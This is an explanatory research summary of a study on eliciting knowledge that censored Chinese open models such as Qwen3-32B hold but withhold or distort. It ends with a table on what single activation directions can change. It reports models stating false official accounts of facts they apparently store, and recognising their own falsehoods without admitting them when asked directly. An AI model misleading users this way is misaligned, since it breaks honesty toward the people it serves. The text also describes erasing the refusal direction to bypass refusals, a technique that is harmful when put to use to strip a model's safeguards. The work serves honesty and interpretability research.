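To test whether a model has stored a fact that it doesn't state, researchers need to ask about facts it is likely to have stored. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from subjects that open models from Chinese developers often avoid or distort, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The study centres on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

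The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 subjects and selected those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, keeping 90 for the final test. They used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 relevant facts and had another model check them. Then they collected ten replies to each question. The larger model openly refused in only 6% of its replies, but contradicted at least one of the facts in 37%.

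A typical reply from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the relevant facts. Over ten replies to a question, it stated 69% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. A false reply is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. The smaller model seemed to know far less, giving 26% of the facts over ten replies, but the figure rose to 73% after further training on honesty in unrelated subjects. That training included nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model's weights.

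Changing the prompt's format or including examples of factual answers helped too, and the best methods also worked on much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1, the share of facts over ten replies rose from 26% to as much as 92%. Some of the improvement may have little to do with honesty, because examples of unrelated conversations also made replies more accurate.

Casademunt and colleagues also erased the refusal direction from the models, then trained them lightly to repair any damage. Open refusals almost disappeared. The share of facts the models stated over ten replies rose from 69% to 86% in the larger model and from 26% to 42% in the smaller one. But the share of the smaller model's replies that contained a false claim also rose, from 45% to 58%. A model that stops refusing may give the official version of events instead of the facts. Steering towards honesty recovered almost as many facts,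 85% in the larger model and 39% in the smaller one.

In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, suppressing refusals mostly produced wrong answers. Suppressing a refusal can reveal a fact only if the model has stored it. Otherwise, the model will probably make something up.

The censored models could also often identify their own false replies. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own replies as if another model had written them, and asked it to check their accuracy. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful replies and 8% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of reply, was 86%, while the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini scored 92%. The smaller model scored 83% on its own replies, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 96% on them.

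The smaller model's answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked directly whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased, it said yes for 21% of its untruthful replies and 52% of its truthful ones, a balanced accuracy of 34%, which is worse than guessing. So a model can state a falsehood, classify it as false when it seems to come from someone else, and still not acknowledge it when asked directly, much as a model can mark a request as harmful without declining it.

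Linear probes classified the same replies with a balanced accuracy of 71% in the larger model and 83% in the smaller one. Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But they trained the probes on identical sentences that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probes may therefore detect that a model is misleading the user rather than that a particular sentence is false. The models' own classifications are better evidence that they can judge the statements.

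### What one direction can move

Storing a fact, judging it true, having a signal that it is available and stating it are four different states. The evidence that a single direction can change them is uneven:

| State | Can one direction move it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is stored | No shared direction is known to change single facts selectively. | Meng and colleagues changed single facts with rank-one edits tied to the subject. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B either way along its correctness direction had the same small effect, as Kazei found. |
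| The model judges it true | Yes, for some decisions, but not reliably in every context. | Marks and Tegmark changed TRUE and FALSE labels on a new topic, and Yang and Jia made models retract answers. Lampinen and colleagues found that truth readings can reverse during a conversation. |
| The model has a signal that it knows the answer | Partly. A direction for familiar names can make a model decline or invent answers, but a familiar name does not guarantee the answer. | Ferrando and colleagues and *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* report strong effects. The detector in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* barely steers. |
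| The model states it | Yes, for whether the model declines. Whether the reply is true also depends on the other states. | Arditi and colleagues controlled refusals in 13 chat models. Erasing the refusal direction from censored models released more facts, but also more false claims in the smaller one, as Casademunt and colleagues found. |
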